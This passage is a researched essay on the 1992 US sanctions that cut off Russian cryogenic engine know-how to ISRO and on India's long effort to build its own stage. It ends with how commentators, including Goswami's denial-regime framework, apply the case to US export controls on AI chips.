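# India's 1992 cryogenic engine denial as a lesson for AI chip controls

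## What was India denied in 1992, and why?

In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) and Glavkosmos, the agency that sold Soviet and later Russian space hardware abroad, over a contract they had signed in January 1991. Glavkosmos had agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket stages and teach ISRO to make them. Under American pressure, Russia backed out of the teaching in July 1993, but it went on to supply the hardware. India then built its own stage, which first flew successfully in January 2014. Commentators now cite the affair in arguments over American export controls on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, usually as evidence that denying a country a technology drives it to self-reliance. How far the case supports them depends first on what the United States kept from India, which was only part of what ISRO had bought.

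### The stage India wanted

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, and a cryogenic stage is that engine together with its tanks and controls. Both propellants are gases at room temperature. Oxygen stays liquid only below −183 °C and hydrogen below −253 °C, as the newspaper The Hindu explains, so the stage has to handle extreme cold a short distance from a flame at over 3,000 °C. The reward is efficiency. Engineers express it as specific impulse, a measure in seconds of how much push an engine gets from each unit of propellant, and the rocket equation turns it into speed:

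gain in speed = specific impulse × 9.81 m/s² × ln(mass at ignition ÷ mass at burnout)

Take an illustrative stage (round numbers, not ISRO's design data) that weighs 2.5 tonnes empty, holds 12.5 tonnes of propellant and carries a 2-tonne satellite. It weighs 17 tonnes at ignition and 4.5 tonnes at burnout, a ratio of 3.78, whose natural logarithm is 1.33. At 454 seconds, a typical value for hydrogen and oxygen, the stage gains about 5.9 km/s. At 300 seconds, roughly what propellants that keep at room temperature deliver, it gains about 3.9 km/s. Cutting the payload doesn't close the gap: take the satellite off altogether and the 300-second stage still reaches only 5.3 km/s. (A real stage with denser propellants would have smaller and lighter tanks, so the example overstates the difference somewhat.)

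India wanted the extra speed for its INSAT communications satellites. These weighed about two tonnes and had to reach geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth. ISRO's existing project, the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, was a rocket for one-tonne earth-observation satellites. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, it was clear by about 1982 that the simplest and cheapest way to build a bigger launcher was to replace the top two stages of that rocket with a single cryogenic one. This design became the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV). Until it worked, India would have to keep paying foreign agencies to launch its INSATs.

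ISRO estimated that developing the engine from scratch would take about 15 years and that buying the technology would cut this to six, so in the late 1980s it looked for a seller. Japan refused to sell its engine. The American company General Dynamics made an offer that Prasad, Jishnu and Girish Kumar describe as unaffordable in *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*. The magazine Swarajya puts it at $800 million, with a US government veto over any transfer of technology. France wanted Rs 1,000 crore (10 billion rupees) for its HM-7 engine, Frontline reports, along with restrictions on commercial launches. ISRO was inclined to accept, but the Finance Ministry rejected the deal. Swarajya gives the French price as $1.2 billion, about double the rupee figure at the exchange rates of the time, so its dollar amounts should be treated with some caution. In the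 mid-1970s, France had offered the same technology for Rs 1 crore, a thousandth of the later price, and ISRO had turned it down to keep its engineers on other work.

US opposition, as well as price, was an obstacle to buying from the West. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) records that Washington protested against the French offer in October 1989 and threatened France with economic sanctions. India signed with Moscow more than a year later.

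The Soviet terms looked far better. Glavkosmos would charge Rs 235 crore (about $128 million at 1991 rates) for two flight-ready stages, an option on three more, and the drawings, documents and materials for making the engine in India. American newspapers and Russian officials later put the deal at $250 million to $350 million, but gave no breakdown to explain the difference. The engine, the KVD-1, produced 7.5 tonnes of thrust but had never flown. Soviet designers had developed it for the N1 Moon rocket, which Moscow scrapped after four failed launches.

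### The rules the sale ran into

Seven governments (the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. The MTCR is an informal arrangement rather than a treaty. Members agree on guidelines and a list of controlled items, and each applies them through its own export law. The main threshold is the ability of a rocket to carry 500 kg over 300 km. According to Ozga, the weight was based on the heavy, crude warheads that a new nuclear state would probably build first, and the range on the distances in most theatres where such a state might use one.

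Category I covers rockets above the threshold, including space launchers, along with their stages and larger engines. Members are to apply a "strong presumption" of denial to requests for these items, though on rare occasions a government may approve a sale if it receives binding assurances about how the item will be used. The guidelines never allow the export of factories or equipment for producing Category I items. The eventual compromise followed the same distinction between a product and the means of making it.

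The engine in the Indian contract had a total impulse about fifty times the limit. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burn time, or equally propellant mass × specific impulse × 9.81. Twelve tonnes of propellant at a specific impulse of 454 seconds give about 53 million newton-seconds, against a limit of 1.1 million. An opinion article in The Week, an Indian magazine, reports the same excess, yet places the deal outside the rules. Prasad and colleagues argue that the engines were exempt because they formed part of a stage, but stages are themselves on the Category I list. India had a better argument in the guidelines' assurance that they did not aim to impede national space programmes, though this covered only programmes that could not contribute to delivering nuclear weapons.

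The regime had no means of punishing anyone. Congress supplied one on 5 November 1990, when it passed a missile sanctions law as part of the annual defence bill. The law covers both the buyer and the seller when a party outside the regime exports, or tries to export, controlled technology to another party outside it and so contributes to the design or production of missiles there. Unless he issues a waiver, the president must then impose at least one penalty (refusal of export licences, a bar on government contracts, or a bar on purchases) for two to five years.

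India signed with Glavkosmos two months later. S. Chandrashekar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, expected trouble. He later told the journalist Gopal Raj, whom The Week quotes, that sanctions were inevitable and the Soviet Union was in no state to resist American pressure, but that nobody at ISRO would listen.

### The sanctions of 11 May 1992

The State Department announced the sanctions on 11 May 1992. They consisted of three bans, each for two years and each confined to Glavkosmos and ISRO:

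- on all US licensed exports to them
- on all imports into the United States from them
- on US government contracts with them

The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) added that ending the deal "could permit us to consider a waiver". The sanctions could not block the export of an engine from Russia, because the United States had no authority over a sale between Moscow and New Delhi. They could only penalize the two agencies for going ahead. For ISRO, the immediate penalty was probably modest. According to a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, State Department spokeswoman Margaret Tutwiler said that Washington had licensed fewer than half a dozen exports of dual-use items in the past. Russia had much more to lose, and pressure on Russia decided the matter.

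### How Russia changed its mind

Moscow's position was awkward because the Soviet Union had declared in February 1990 that it adhered to the MTCR's export guidelines. Russian officials said the contract complied with them, and Glavkosmos's chairman, Aleksandr Dunayev, called for an international inspection to prove it. On a visit to New Delhi days before the sanctions, First Deputy Prime Minister Gennadi Burbulis insisted that the sale would go through, then suggested submitting it to neutral experts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* (1992).

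The refusal held for about a year, and Boris Yeltsin gave the first sign of a compromise. The White House's *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993) records that he told Bill Clinton in Vancouver on 4 April 1993 that Russia was reliable and could not renege on a Soviet contract. He then offered "to deliver the engines without delivering the technology" and asked for an agreement on space launches in return. The final settlement consisted almost entirely of these terms.

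Russia's negotiators did not follow it up, and in June Washington decided to sanction more Russian space companies, including the Salyut design bureau, but delayed the sanctions until 15 July to leave time for a deal. Officials told reporters that the administration had also offered "billions" in potential contracts, including the chance to launch American commercial satellites on Russian rockets (Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993)).

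The two presidents met again in Tokyo on 10 July, five days before the deadline. Clinton said he had thought the matter was settled in Vancouver, and pointed to how much Russia stood to gain from launches and joint space projects. Yeltsin replied that he had fired his negotiators. He proposed that Russia transfer no technology, and the United States impose no sanctions, until 1 January. In the White House's *Memcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1993), he also complains that Congress passed its law after Moscow had signed with India. In fact, the law was passed two months before the signing.

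The new team flew to Washington, and on 16 July the State Department announced that Russia had agreed to freeze the sale, renegotiate it with India, and follow the MTCR guidelines from 1 November. Lynn Davis, the chief American negotiator, said that Russia might still ship "a few engines" and that the United States had no strong view about it (Scherr 1993, *US, Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines*). On the same day, a Russian diplomat handed India's ambassador in Moscow a paper invoking force majeure, the contract clause for events beyond a party's control.

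Russia's parliament resisted, resolving that any agreement on the MTCR needed its ratification, and Glavkosmos said it would keep fulfilling the contract until the government ordered otherwise. Yuri Koptev, who had led the Russian team, defended the bargain at a parliamentary hearing by saying that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India (India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993)). Davis maintained that Washington was not compensating Russia for lost revenue. That may be formally right, but the rewards followed within weeks. In September the two countries agreed on $400 million of American purchases for the space station over four years, and on Russian launches of nine geostationary satellites up to 2000, at prices close to Western ones. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation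 in Space*, later put NASA's purchases from Russia in fiscal years 1994 to 1997 at nearly $650 million.

### What India got instead

India could have cancelled. Frontline suggests that the government did not want to, because Russia was its main arms supplier. The revised terms looked like this:

| | January 1991 | Revised, 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight stages | 2 | 4 |
| Option for more | 3 | 3, at $3 million each |
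| Mock-up stages for ground work | none | 2 |
| Know-how and production equipment | included | withheld |
| Price | Rs 235 crore | the same value, later restated in dollars |

Counts of the engines vary. An Indian minister told parliament that Russia would sell four, with an option for three more (The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*). The trade weekly Flight International reported seven flight engines plus two mock-ups, the Wisconsin Project's *Russia* lists "up to nine", and the Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation* lists seven working units and one ground demonstrator. Most of these counts describe the same hardware. ISRO took up the option, so it received seven flight stages, and the two mock-ups bring the total to nine. Only Takshashila's single demonstrator doesn't fit.

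A large share of the original contract price was presumably for learning to build the stage. Four flight stages at $3 million each come to $12 million, less than a tenth of the contract. Part of the rest must have paid for designing a stage specially for ISRO. India still paid the full amount, and the switch from rupees to dollars nearly doubled the cost in its own currency. In place of the know-how, it received two more stages and the mock-ups.

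So the denial was partial. India got enough hardware to begin flying the GSLV in 2001, but lost the instruction that would have let it stop buying more. Davis acknowledged that some information had still reached India early on, but denied that any serious transfer had taken place. ISRO scientists went further, claiming in September 1993 that they had the engine's drawings. Neither source is neutral, since Davis had a settlement to defend and ISRO had reason to play down its loss.

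### The dispute over motive

Washington's stated reason was that the technology could be used in missiles. Its spokesman Richard Boucher said of rocket technology that "there's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes," so the restriction had to apply to the technology itself, whatever India's intentions (Scherr (1992), in *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*). Gary Milhollin and Gerard White of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, had warned in December 1991 that Soviet rocket deals could help turn India and Brazil into intercontinental missile threats. They added that the Soviets had offered to build a plant to produce the engine, which would let India supply missiles to others. The Indian columnist Girilal Jain quoted them with some sympathy a few days after the sanctions (Jain, in *India should support US on rocket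 technology ban*).

ISRO replied that the engine was useless as a weapon, and a group of 60 scientists, many of them American, agreed. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so a missile that uses it cannot be kept fuelled and ready to launch. The scientists estimated that preparation would take up to three months and noted that no country had ever powered a ballistic missile with hydrogen. The three months probably refers to a whole launch campaign, since crews fill the tanks during the countdown. The objection is still right about the KVD-1, and the American side nearly conceded it when Davis let a few engines through.

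The worry about know-how is harder to dismiss. Someone who learns to build a cryogenic stage also learns about high-speed pumps, advanced manufacturing and how to integrate the stages of a large rocket, and some of that carries over to missiles with other fuels. India's record gave some grounds for suspicion, since it had test-fired the Agni ballistic missile in 1989, and American research found imported technology in both the Agni and ISRO's first satellite launcher. The risk that Washington described was real but probably small, because India already had large solid-fuel motors and made the Vikas engine, which was based on French technology and suited a missile far better because its propellants can be stored at room temperature.

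Others suspected that the missile argument was a cover for trade protection. The *Moscow News* blamed an American aerospace lobby afraid of losing jobs. The suspicion is plausible. According to Ozga, the United States was thinking about competition in the launch business as well as missiles when it first banned exports of launcher technology in 1972. General Dynamics had tried to sell ISRO an engine of the same kind. Tutwiler admitted in 1992 that an American firm had discussed supplying one months earlier, though she said it had dropped the idea on its own. In Vancouver, Clinton told Yeltsin that he was interested in getting the Europeans to give Russia a separate segment of the launch market, which would help Russia "without hurting our market".

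Protecting American launch firms does not explain the sanctions well, though. By the summer of 1992 the United States had used the same law against organisations in Iran, North Korea and Syria, none of which had a launch business that threatened American firms. It had also risked a quarrel with an ally by opposing the French offer to India. The settlement let Russia, a much stronger competitor than India, into the commercial launch market, and left India with seven stages to fly. Koptev did tell the Russian parliament that cancelling would remove a potential rival to both Russia and the United States, but he was explaining why the bargain suited Moscow. Commercial interest clearly shaped the terms on which Russia gave way, but the evidence that it led Washington to object in the first place is much weaker.

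## How did India build its own cryogenic stage, and what did the denial cost?

ISRO had worked on cryogenic engines, on and off, for two decades before Russia withdrew its offer to teach it the technology. In 1971 a team of seven started on an engine that would burn liquid oxygen with kerosene, so that only one propellant had to be very cold. ISRO closed the project in 1974, after the team had built a crude version with 500 kg of thrust, to concentrate on the Vikas engine. About 35 ISRO engineers had put in 100 man-years of work on Vikas in France. That work gave ISRO solid experience with large liquid engines, but not with cryogenic ones. Frontline argues that India would have mastered cryogenics much earlier if it had kept the 1971 project going.

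A study team set up in December 1982 produced a 15-volume plan for a hydrogen engine with 10 tonnes of thrust, and recommended building a one-tonne version first. Money for the small engine came only in 1986. One prototype blew up in 1988 because the engineers had cleaned its nozzle with liquid nitrogen, which froze and clogged it. Engines of this size eventually ran for up to 600 seconds, according to Frontline's *The cryogenic quest* (2001).

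In November 1990 the government approved the GSLV at a cost of Rs 756 crore. The plan called for a first launch in 1995–96 and a 12-tonne engine of ISRO's own design. Two months later ISRO signed the Russian contract and switched to the smaller KVD-1. When Russia withdrew the know-how, ISRO therefore had a rocket planned around a Russian engine.

### What ISRO learned from Russia

Moscow supplied some technical documents before the contract changed. S. Ramakrishnan, who ran ISRO's propulsion centre from 2010 to 2012, says in Frontline's *Will be able to repeat the success* (2014) that "there was no technology transfer", but also that Indian firms built the engine from drawings based on those documents. Both statements can be true because the documents were in Russian and full of ambiguities, and the engineers had only just begun the long exchange that would have cleared these up.

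After 1993 the Russians refused to explain several critical parts, including the valve that meters liquid oxygen and the booster pump. Ramakrishnan thinks this was because Russia's space industry was short of money and wanted to keep selling finished stages to ISRO. But Russian engineers still had to prepare those stages at the Indian launch site, where ISRO staff could watch and ask questions. Russia also supplied equipment for storing and loading the propellants. ISRO installed this equipment itself and practised by filling a mock-up stage in 2000.

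Sanskriti Magazine repeats an allegation that four covert flights from Moscow brought documents and equipment to India, and that Nambi Narayanan, a senior ISRO cryogenics engineer, told Indian media he had been on board. The allegation is unproven and fits poorly with Ramakrishnan's account of an abrupt stop.

### The Indian engine

ISRO began the Cryogenic Upper Stage project in April 1994. Its budget was Rs 300 crore, or a little under $100 million, according to *How ISRO developed the indigenous cryogenic engine*, a January 2014 article. That was more than the original price of the whole Russian contract. The whole rocket, the GSLV, cost far more. Flight International reported that it took almost half of India's $330 million space budget for 1995–96.

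ISRO does not seem to have announced a firm completion date. Its chairman, U.R. Rao, told The Hindu in July 1993 that a GSLV with an Indian engine would be ready in about four years, but his engineers privately estimated ten.

The goal was a one-to-one replacement for the Russian stage. The figures for the two engines show how closely ISRO kept to the original:

| | KVD-1 (Russian) | CE-7.5 (Indian) |
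|---|---|---|
| Thrust in vacuum | 73.6 kN | 73.55 kN |
| Specific impulse | 461 seconds | 454 seconds |
| Engine cycle | Staged combustion | Staged combustion |
| Height × diameter | 2.14 m × 1.56 m | 2.14 m × 1.56 m |
| Dry mass | 282 kg | 435 kg |

The Russian thrust and specific impulse come from *RD-56M*, an entry in Encyclopedia Astronautica. The Indian thrust comes from ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage* and includes two small steering engines. The Russian figure almost certainly includes steering engines too, since the main chamber alone produces 69.6 kN. The difference in mass seems too large for engines this similar, so the two mass figures probably include different parts. The gap in specific impulse may also be smaller in practice, because the KVD-1 was less efficient in flight than its makers had predicted.

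Both engines use staged combustion, which is the main reason the design was so hard to copy. Any large liquid engine needs pumps to force propellant into its combustion chamber, and the pumps need a turbine to drive them. In the simpler gas-generator cycle, the engine burns a little propellant separately, runs the gas through the turbine and dumps it overboard. Staged combustion puts that gas to use:

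1. Liquid hydrogen flows around the thrust chamber and cools it.
2. The hydrogen burns with a little oxygen in a separate gas generator, which leaves a hot gas that is still mostly hydrogen.
3. This gas spins the turbine.
4. It then enters the thrust chamber, meets the rest of the oxygen and burns completely.

The engine wastes almost nothing this way. But the gas leaving the turbine has to enter a chamber at nearly 60 times atmospheric pressure, so the pumps must reach a much higher pressure than in the simpler cycle. The turbopump turns at about 40,000 revolutions a minute and moves up to 18 kg of propellant a second. Its turbine runs at over 500 °C, a short distance from pumps full of liquid hydrogen. Starting the engine is also delicate, because the pumps run on gas from the same generator they supply with propellant. Tank pressure and stored gas have to start the process.

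The parts were also hard to make. The thrust chamber required vacuum brazing, which joins metal parts with molten filler in an airless furnace, and the engineering firm Godrej needed more than a year just to set up the facility. Another company, MTAR, built the turbopump. ISRO had both firms make even the earliest prototypes, instead of mastering the engine first and handing over production later. Many of the first parts were defective.

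Ramakrishnan calls the engine "identical" to the Russian one, apart from Indian igniters and explosive-operated valves, and says that ISRO changed more in the rest of the stage. ISRO's current chairman, V. Narayanan, still describes it as "the technology which was denied to India" in Deccan Chronicle's *India Mastered Cryogenic Engine Technology Once Denied to It* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right, because the design was Russian but India had to work out most of the manufacturing and nearly all of the fixes alone. Ramakrishnan says that copying a design without its "know-why" can be harder than starting afresh.

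### From the test stand to orbit

ISRO first fired the engine on 16 February 2000, and it ran for 15 of the planned 30 seconds. Frontline reported at the time that a punctured helium tube had cut off the hydrogen and that the test had given the scientists "a feel" of the technology. Ramakrishnan later described a more violent failure, probably in the same test, in which leaking hydrogen caught fire, the flame cut a control line, the hydrogen supply closed, and the engine blew up and damaged the test stand.

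In April 2001, ISRO still expected to fly the Indian stage in 2003. By December 2001, three engines had run for a total of more than an hour and a half, including one that ran continuously for over 16 minutes. A complete stage later fired on the ground for 720 seconds, the full duration needed for a flight, which Ramakrishnan says the Russians had never done in a ground test. The engine chosen for the first flight passed a 200-second test in December 2008, according to an ISRO statement carried by SpaceNews.

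Meanwhile the GSLV flew with Russian stages, and its record was poor:

| Flight | Cryogenic stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2001 | Russian | Orbit too low for the satellite to correct |
| 8 May 2003 | Russian | Success |
| 20 September 2004 | Russian | Success |
| 10 July 2006 | Russian | Destroyed after a booster failed at lift-off |
| 2 September 2007 | Russian | Low orbit, which the satellite corrected |
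| 15 April 2010 | Indian | Failure |
| 25 December 2010 | Russian | Destroyed after connections to the boosters broke |
| 5 January 2014 | Indian | Success |

The Russian stages were heavier than ISRO had expected. The Russians raised the engine's maximum thrust to compensate, but the first GSLV still carried a satellite of only 1.5 tonnes, instead of the planned 2.5 tonnes. Frontline counts two successes in the six flights with Russian stages. It attributes two of the four failures (2001 and December 2010) to the stages and the other two to Indian boosters. India's national auditor, however, counts the 2001 and 2007 flights as successes.

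On 15 April 2010, the Indian engine ignited but did not keep burning. A small booster pump, which feeds liquid hydrogen to the main turbopump, stopped within two seconds. The main pump then drew in vapour along with the liquid, the gas generator got too little fuel, and the engine stopped. ISRO's investigators concluded that the booster pump's stoppage was the only cause. They then improved the pump's design, manufacture and testing to guard against every failure they could think of. ISRO also built a facility for igniting the engine in a vacuum, where it could test the first three seconds.

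ISRO called off the next attempt, on 19 August 2013, in the last hours of the countdown. A fuel tank in the second stage, which was not cryogenic, had cracked because its aluminium alloy was prone to corrosion under stress. ISRO was already replacing the alloy on its other rockets, but the GSLV flew so rarely that it still used old tanks.

ISRO launched again on 5 January 2014 and placed the 1,982 kg communications satellite GSAT-14 accurately in orbit. It had chosen a lighter payload than the 2,220 kg satellite lost in 2010. The government told parliament in Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014) that India was the sixth nation to prove cryogenic technology.

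By 30 October 2026, the Indian stage had flown 14 times, with 12 successes. The second failure came on 12 August 2021, when hydrogen pressure in the tank fell, most likely because a valve leaked, and the booster pump again failed to deliver enough fuel. In July 2025 the stage launched NISAR, a radar satellite built jointly by NASA and ISRO. Across both versions, the GSLV has launched 20 times, with 14 successes, two partial failures and four failures.

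ISRO designed a separate engine, the CE-20, for its heavier rocket, the LVM3. It has about 19 tonnes of thrust and uses the simpler gas-generator cycle (Tarafdar, 2015, *Indigenously developed high thrust cryogenic rocket engine ground tested*). So when ISRO was free to choose, it accepted a less efficient cycle that was easier to build. The CE-7.5 used the harder cycle because of the 1991 purchase.

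### How much time and money India lost

The size of the delay depends heavily on the starting point:

| Counting from | Time to the success of January 2014 |
|---|---|
| US sanctions, May 1992 | 21 years 8 months |
| Start of the Indian project, April 1994 | 19 years 9 months |
| Rao's forecast, about mid-1997 | about 16½ years |
| ISRO's 2001 schedule, a flight in 2003 | 10 to 11 years |

None of these is the delay that the denial caused, since India would have needed time to build a stage even with Russian help. In the late 1980s, ISRO estimated that building one would take 15 years alone or six with imported technology. The first estimate was fairly accurate, since the Indian stage made its first, failed flight 16 years after the project began. If the second was about as accurate, ISRO would have had a stage in the late 1990s. But it would have had no rocket to put it on, because the GSLV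 did not fly until 2001, even with a ready-made Russian stage. That suggests the denial delayed India by at most about 13 years. The delay could have been longer, though, because renegotiating the contract and waiting for late Russian deliveries may have held up the rocket too.

The real delay was probably shorter. The Russians would have been teaching ISRO to build an engine that had never flown, and Indian firms would still have had to learn to braze thrust chambers and make turbopumps. But the booster pump that failed in 2010 was among the parts Russia had refused to explain, and a few answers from its designers might have saved almost four years. A reasonable guess is that, with the know-how, an Indian stage would have flown successfully between 2002 and 2006, which would mean the denial delayed India by roughly eight to twelve years.

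ISRO's own indecision delayed the stage about as much as the denial did. Its study team delivered a plan for an Indian engine in late 1983, but full development of an Indian stage started more than ten years later. ISRO estimated that development would take 15 years, so starting at once would have produced a stage in about 1998.

The financial cost is easy to exaggerate. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of Launch Services* (2016) found that India paid Rs 4,366.54 crore, very roughly $900 million, to launch 12 communications satellites on European Ariane rockets between 2000 and 2015. Ten of them weighed more than 2.6 tonnes, too much for the GSLV with either engine. Of the other two, INSAT-3B was launched in March 2000, before any GSLV had flown.

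That leaves INSAT-3D, launched in 2013 for $82.2 million. Based on the government's budget for ten GSLVs, one would have cost about Rs 227 crore, or $43 million at the INSAT-3D contract's exchange rate. The extra cost was therefore about $40 million, of which $18.4 million came from ISRO letting a cheaper offer lapse and holding a second tender. The denial's share could be much larger if a working stage in the early 2000s would also have brought forward the heavier rocket, but there is no good way to estimate this. The auditor's count also leaves out the INSATs that India launched on foreign rockets in the 1990s.

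Three satellites that had cost Rs 611.90 crore also ran six to seven years late while they waited for a GSLV. The auditor blamed the space department for getting them approved before the Indian stage had flown, and the department replied that all three had also gone through design changes. The two rockets lost in 2010 cost Rs 405 crore, according to figures from Prasad and colleagues.

Most of this damage came after about 2008. Until then ISRO had Russian stages to fly, and it never ran out of them. The seventh was still unused in 2014.

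### The 1994 espionage case

Some Indians blame a police case for the delay. In late 1994, police in Kerala arrested Nambi Narayanan and another ISRO engineer on suspicion of passing rocket secrets to Pakistan through two Maldivian women. Srinivasan (2013), in *Who killed the ISRO's cryogenic engine?*, calls the case a "made-up spying incident" and says it caused a delay of about 20 years.

The courts have cleared the engineers. India's Central Bureau of Investigation took over the case and reported in 1996 that the allegations were false, and a magistrate discharged the accused. Kerala's government tried to reopen the investigation, but the Supreme Court stopped it in 1998. In September 2018 the Supreme Court held that the police had arrested Narayanan needlessly, awarded him Rs 50 lakh (5 million rupees) and set up a committee to look into the officers' conduct.

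Narayanan and others have suggested that American intelligence arranged the case to cripple India's cryogenic work. Courts have ruled that the police wronged the engineers, but none has found that a foreign government instigated the case.

The arrests may well have slowed the project, which was only months old and lost one of its most senior people. But Srinivasan's figure of 20 years is about the length of the whole project, which would leave no time for the engineering. V. Gnanagandhi, who had joined the cryogenic team in 1984, was still directing the project in 2001. When Frontline asked Ramakrishnan why the stage had taken so long, he cited missing explanations from Russia and problems with materials and testing, and did not mention the case. The case probably accounts for a small part of the delay, though nobody has measured its effect.

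### India joins the MTCR

India became a member of the MTCR in June 2016, two and a half years after its stage first worked. Prasad and colleagues credit the United States with taking the initiative and explain its change of heart by a shared concern about China. (Bhandari (2023), in *What Does the United States' MTCR Policy Reform Mean for India's Space Sector?*, dates India's entry to 2015, which is when it applied.)

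Membership did not immediately ease India's access to American suppliers. Bhandari notes that the United States kept a presumption of denial for satellite exports even to fellow members, and announced a switch to case-by-case review only in 2023. India agreed to apply to its own exports the guidelines that the United States had invoked against the Russian sale.

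## Who cites the episode in debates over AI, and what do they conclude?

Writers on AI controls often recall that other countries once denied India technology, but few name the cryogenic engine. Most list "space" alongside nuclear technology among past denials, then base their arguments on something else. Of those who do draw a lesson from this history, some conclude that India must build its own chips and models, and others that it needs more partners.

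### The AI Diffusion Rule

The comparison became topical in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips and some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. India was in the second tier, whose members could buy chips within limits.

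Indian buyers had four routes, according to Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*. The limits below are in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Route | Limit |
|---|---|
| Approval as a "national validated end user" | 100,000 per company by 2025, rising to 320,000 by 2027 |
| One-time licences | 50,000 for the whole country until 2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
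| Exemption for small purchases | 1,700 per company per year |
| An older "general validated end user" scheme | Unclear |

India was nowhere near these limits. The government's IndiaAI Mission was planning for 10,000 to 18,000 chips, and the one-time licences alone would have covered it almost three times over. India mainly stood to lose the freedom to buy chips without asking permission. The first route carried heavy conditions, though. Companies had to meet American cybersecurity standards and stop relying on Chinese suppliers, and Sahu and Rao expected approvals to depend on assurances between the two governments.

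Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian computer company HCL, reacted as if the limits were much tighter. In DQIndia's *US imposing restrictions on import of GPUs to India*, he calls them "reminiscent of the export controls on space and atomic energy", though he does not mention the cryogenic engine. He says India's engineers overcame those controls by creating their own technologies, so India should now fund chips based on RISC-V, a free and open standard. He thinks India might have its own Nvidia in ten years. Chowdhry cites the earlier success as encouragement but does not consider whether an AI chip is harder to build than a rocket or a reactor.

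An East Asia Forum article, which Poch (2025) reposted as *India needs a strategy reboot after US AI controls*, is one of the few to name the engine. In a single sentence about American credibility, it lists cryogenic engines and civilian nuclear reactors as technology that Washington had restricted before. The article recommends a bilateral deal that would let companies from both countries work together without regulatory obstacles, rather than self-reliance. It is somewhat hopeful about the general validated end user scheme, which Sahu and Rao thought might no longer apply to India.

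The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. Officials said it would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to the second tier. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* welcomed the decision, but conceded that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years even under the rule. It warned that the limits would have pushed investment and talent towards first-tier countries. It also described India as highly unlikely to develop advanced AI chips quickly on its own, because it depends heavily on foreign software and machinery. The paper drew its historical parallel with the spread of nuclear weapons rather than with the space programme.

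The rule's withdrawal left India's access uncertain. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, case-by-case licence reviews replaced the rule. Bhandari (2026) adds in *Build, Not Buy* that the US Government Accountability Office has since found that the withdrawal is not formally complete until the administration submits it to Congress.

Indian commentators continued to cite the history of denial after the repeal. *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, published in India's World, appeals to India's experience of technology denial in general and concludes that the country should work more closely with foreign partners while it still can. That is nearly the opposite of Chowdhry's conclusion. *Heads you win, tails I lose*, also in India's World, lists Cold War controls on nuclear and space technology as an early case of great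 powers restricting what others can buy, and the AI Diffusion Rule as a later one.

Kush Sharma's *From Pressure to Power*, an essay published by India Foundation, states most plainly that the cryogenic denial backfired, but it is about the tariffs that Donald Trump imposed on India in 2025, not AI. Sharma names both the engine and the January 2014 flight, and argues that American pressure forced Indian scientists to develop the technology themselves. Sharma also credits the denial with too much, including the launch of over a hundred satellites on a single rocket. That rocket was a Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, which has no cryogenic stage.

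### Goswami's framework

The most developed version of the argument comes from Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, which the Takshashila Institution published in February 2026. Goswami's main text names the GSLV but never the cryogenic engine, and treats India's space programme as one case. He sorts cases of technology denial with two grids. The first describes the countries imposing the controls:

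| | Suppliers cooperate closely | Suppliers cooperate little |
|---|---|---|
| **They control most of the supply chain** | "Iron Gate": nuclear technology | "Fragile Bloc": American supercomputers in the 1990s |
| **They control little of it** | "Paper Wall": biotechnology | "Hollow Threat": encryption in the 1990s |

The second describes the target:

| | Many other partners | Few other partners |
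|---|---|---|
| **Strong research base** | "Resilient Transformer": India's space programme | "Determined Innovator": India's nuclear programme |
| **Weak research base** | "Dependent Opportunist": Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes | "Vulnerable Dependent": North Korea and advanced chips |

Goswami then pairs a cell from each grid. In his scheme, denial works when an Iron Gate faces a Vulnerable Dependent, as with Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s. His example of an Iron Gate facing a Determined Innovator is India's nuclear programme, which mastered the whole fuel cycle after decades of delay and at great cost.

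He puts China in the same cell as India's space programme, because it has strong laboratories and can look for partners outside the American bloc. The controls on chips for China go in the Fragile Bloc. The United States and its allies hold critical points in the supply chain, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits, but they do not cooperate smoothly. From this pairing, Goswami predicts that China will follow India's path in space, "just much faster":

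- The controls will seriously hold back Chinese chipmaking for about three to five years.
- By 2030, China will make chips that are worse than the best Western ones but adequate for most civilian and military uses.
- In about a decade, it will reach parity, and the world will have lastingly separate technology markets.

He expects controls on AI itself to do even worse, since algorithms and methods spread more easily than machines. He advises governments to keep any controls narrow, coordinate them with other suppliers, and limit them to five to seven years when the target has a strong research base.

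The framework is useful for asking who else could supply the target, which simpler versions of the self-reliance story leave out. But Goswami's treatment of the Indian case has several problems.

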